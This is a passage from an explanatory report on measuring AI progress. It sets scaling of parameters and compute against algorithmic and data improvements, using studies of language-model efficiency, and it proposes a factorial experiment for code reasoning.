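The results also change when models are compared by number of parameters instead of compute. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on hard math and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Yet MMLU-Pro was one of the benchmarks on which the curve relating score to compute stayed stable. This is probably because newer 13-billion-parameter models train on more tokens and so use more compute.

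### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Research on algorithmic progress covers a longer period and tries to separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text, so their results don't directly apply to coding benchmarks.

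They assumed that better methods make every parameter and token count for more each year. In their formula, a model with N parameters in year Y has an effective size of

N_eff = N × e^(α(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and α is the rate of progress. Training tokens get the same treatment with their own rate. Fitting a scaling law with these effective quantities, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Like the densing law, this estimate combines better data with better algorithms.

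Ho and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models among its causes. From an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-3, more parameters accounted for 57% of the predicted improvement, more data for 36% and better methods for about 7%. Across the pairs they examined, scaling accounted for roughly 60 to 95%. But they warn that new methods and larger models arrived at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Extrapolating their estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

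Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that figure by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold one. The effects of some improvements evidently overlap, so crediting each with its full individual gain would count some of the benefit twice.

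They found a different kind of interaction when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale.

The researchers extended this trend to the compute levels of 2023, where they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

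| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of parameters and training tokens | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same improvements would yield only about a 20-fold gain. There is then no single way to divide the progress between algorithms and compute because, as with model size and reasoning, part of the gain required both.

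The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. A mixture-of-experts design may need half the compute of a dense transformer at every scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would then appear to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but would show no progress against dense transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. A densing-style rate for code would have the same problem if newer recipes helped large models more than small ones.

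The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 levels is long, and small errors in the fitted trend could make a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data quality or anything developed after 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates of progress nearly tenfold, and that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

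*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the link with scale. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and looked for methods to suit them. If compute stopped growing, they might find more methods that help small models. The historical data can't rule this out, because compute grew throughout the period.

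### Study designs that could separate the causes

Each kind of study holds some causes fixed and leaves others mixed together:

| Design | Example | What it isolates | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of released models | The 92 open models | Associations with size, tokens and code share | The influence of date, developer and unreleased models |
| Several sizes, one recipe | Luo and colleagues' 117 code models | Parameters and tokens | Whether the effect holds for other recipes |
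| One size, several recipes | Meta's execution-trace experiment | Training data | Whether the effect holds at other sizes |
| One model, two settings | Reasoning on and off | Reasoning | Whether the effect holds for other models |
| Every combination of two changes | CodeReasoner at two sizes | Both changes and their interaction | Whether the result holds at larger sizes or in other families |

The last design, called a crossed or factorial experiment, is the only one in the table that can show how much of a gain requires both changes. A well-known example outside language models used SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which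 suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han made the same kind of exchange between old and new with language models, combining model designs from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo 2 with training datasets from 2019 to 2025. The datasets accounted for most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest one reason for caution. If a design helps mainly at large scale, an experiment with small models will underestimate its benefit.

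No published experiment appears to test every combination of model size, training data and reasoning on a code-reasoning benchmark. Researchers could start by pretraining models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same 6 trillion tokens. They would then train two versions of each on another trillion tokens, one with execution traces in the data and one without. After identical post-training, they would test all four versions with reasoning on and off. The eight scores would show the effect of each change under every combination of the other two, and that effect could be averaged over the six possible orders of making the changes.

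By the 6ND formula, training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs before post-training, close to the estimate for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B alone. The tests should include long outputs and values inside loops as well as short functions. Training each version three times from the end of pretraining would add about 50% to the compute and show whether the differences exceed the variation between runs.
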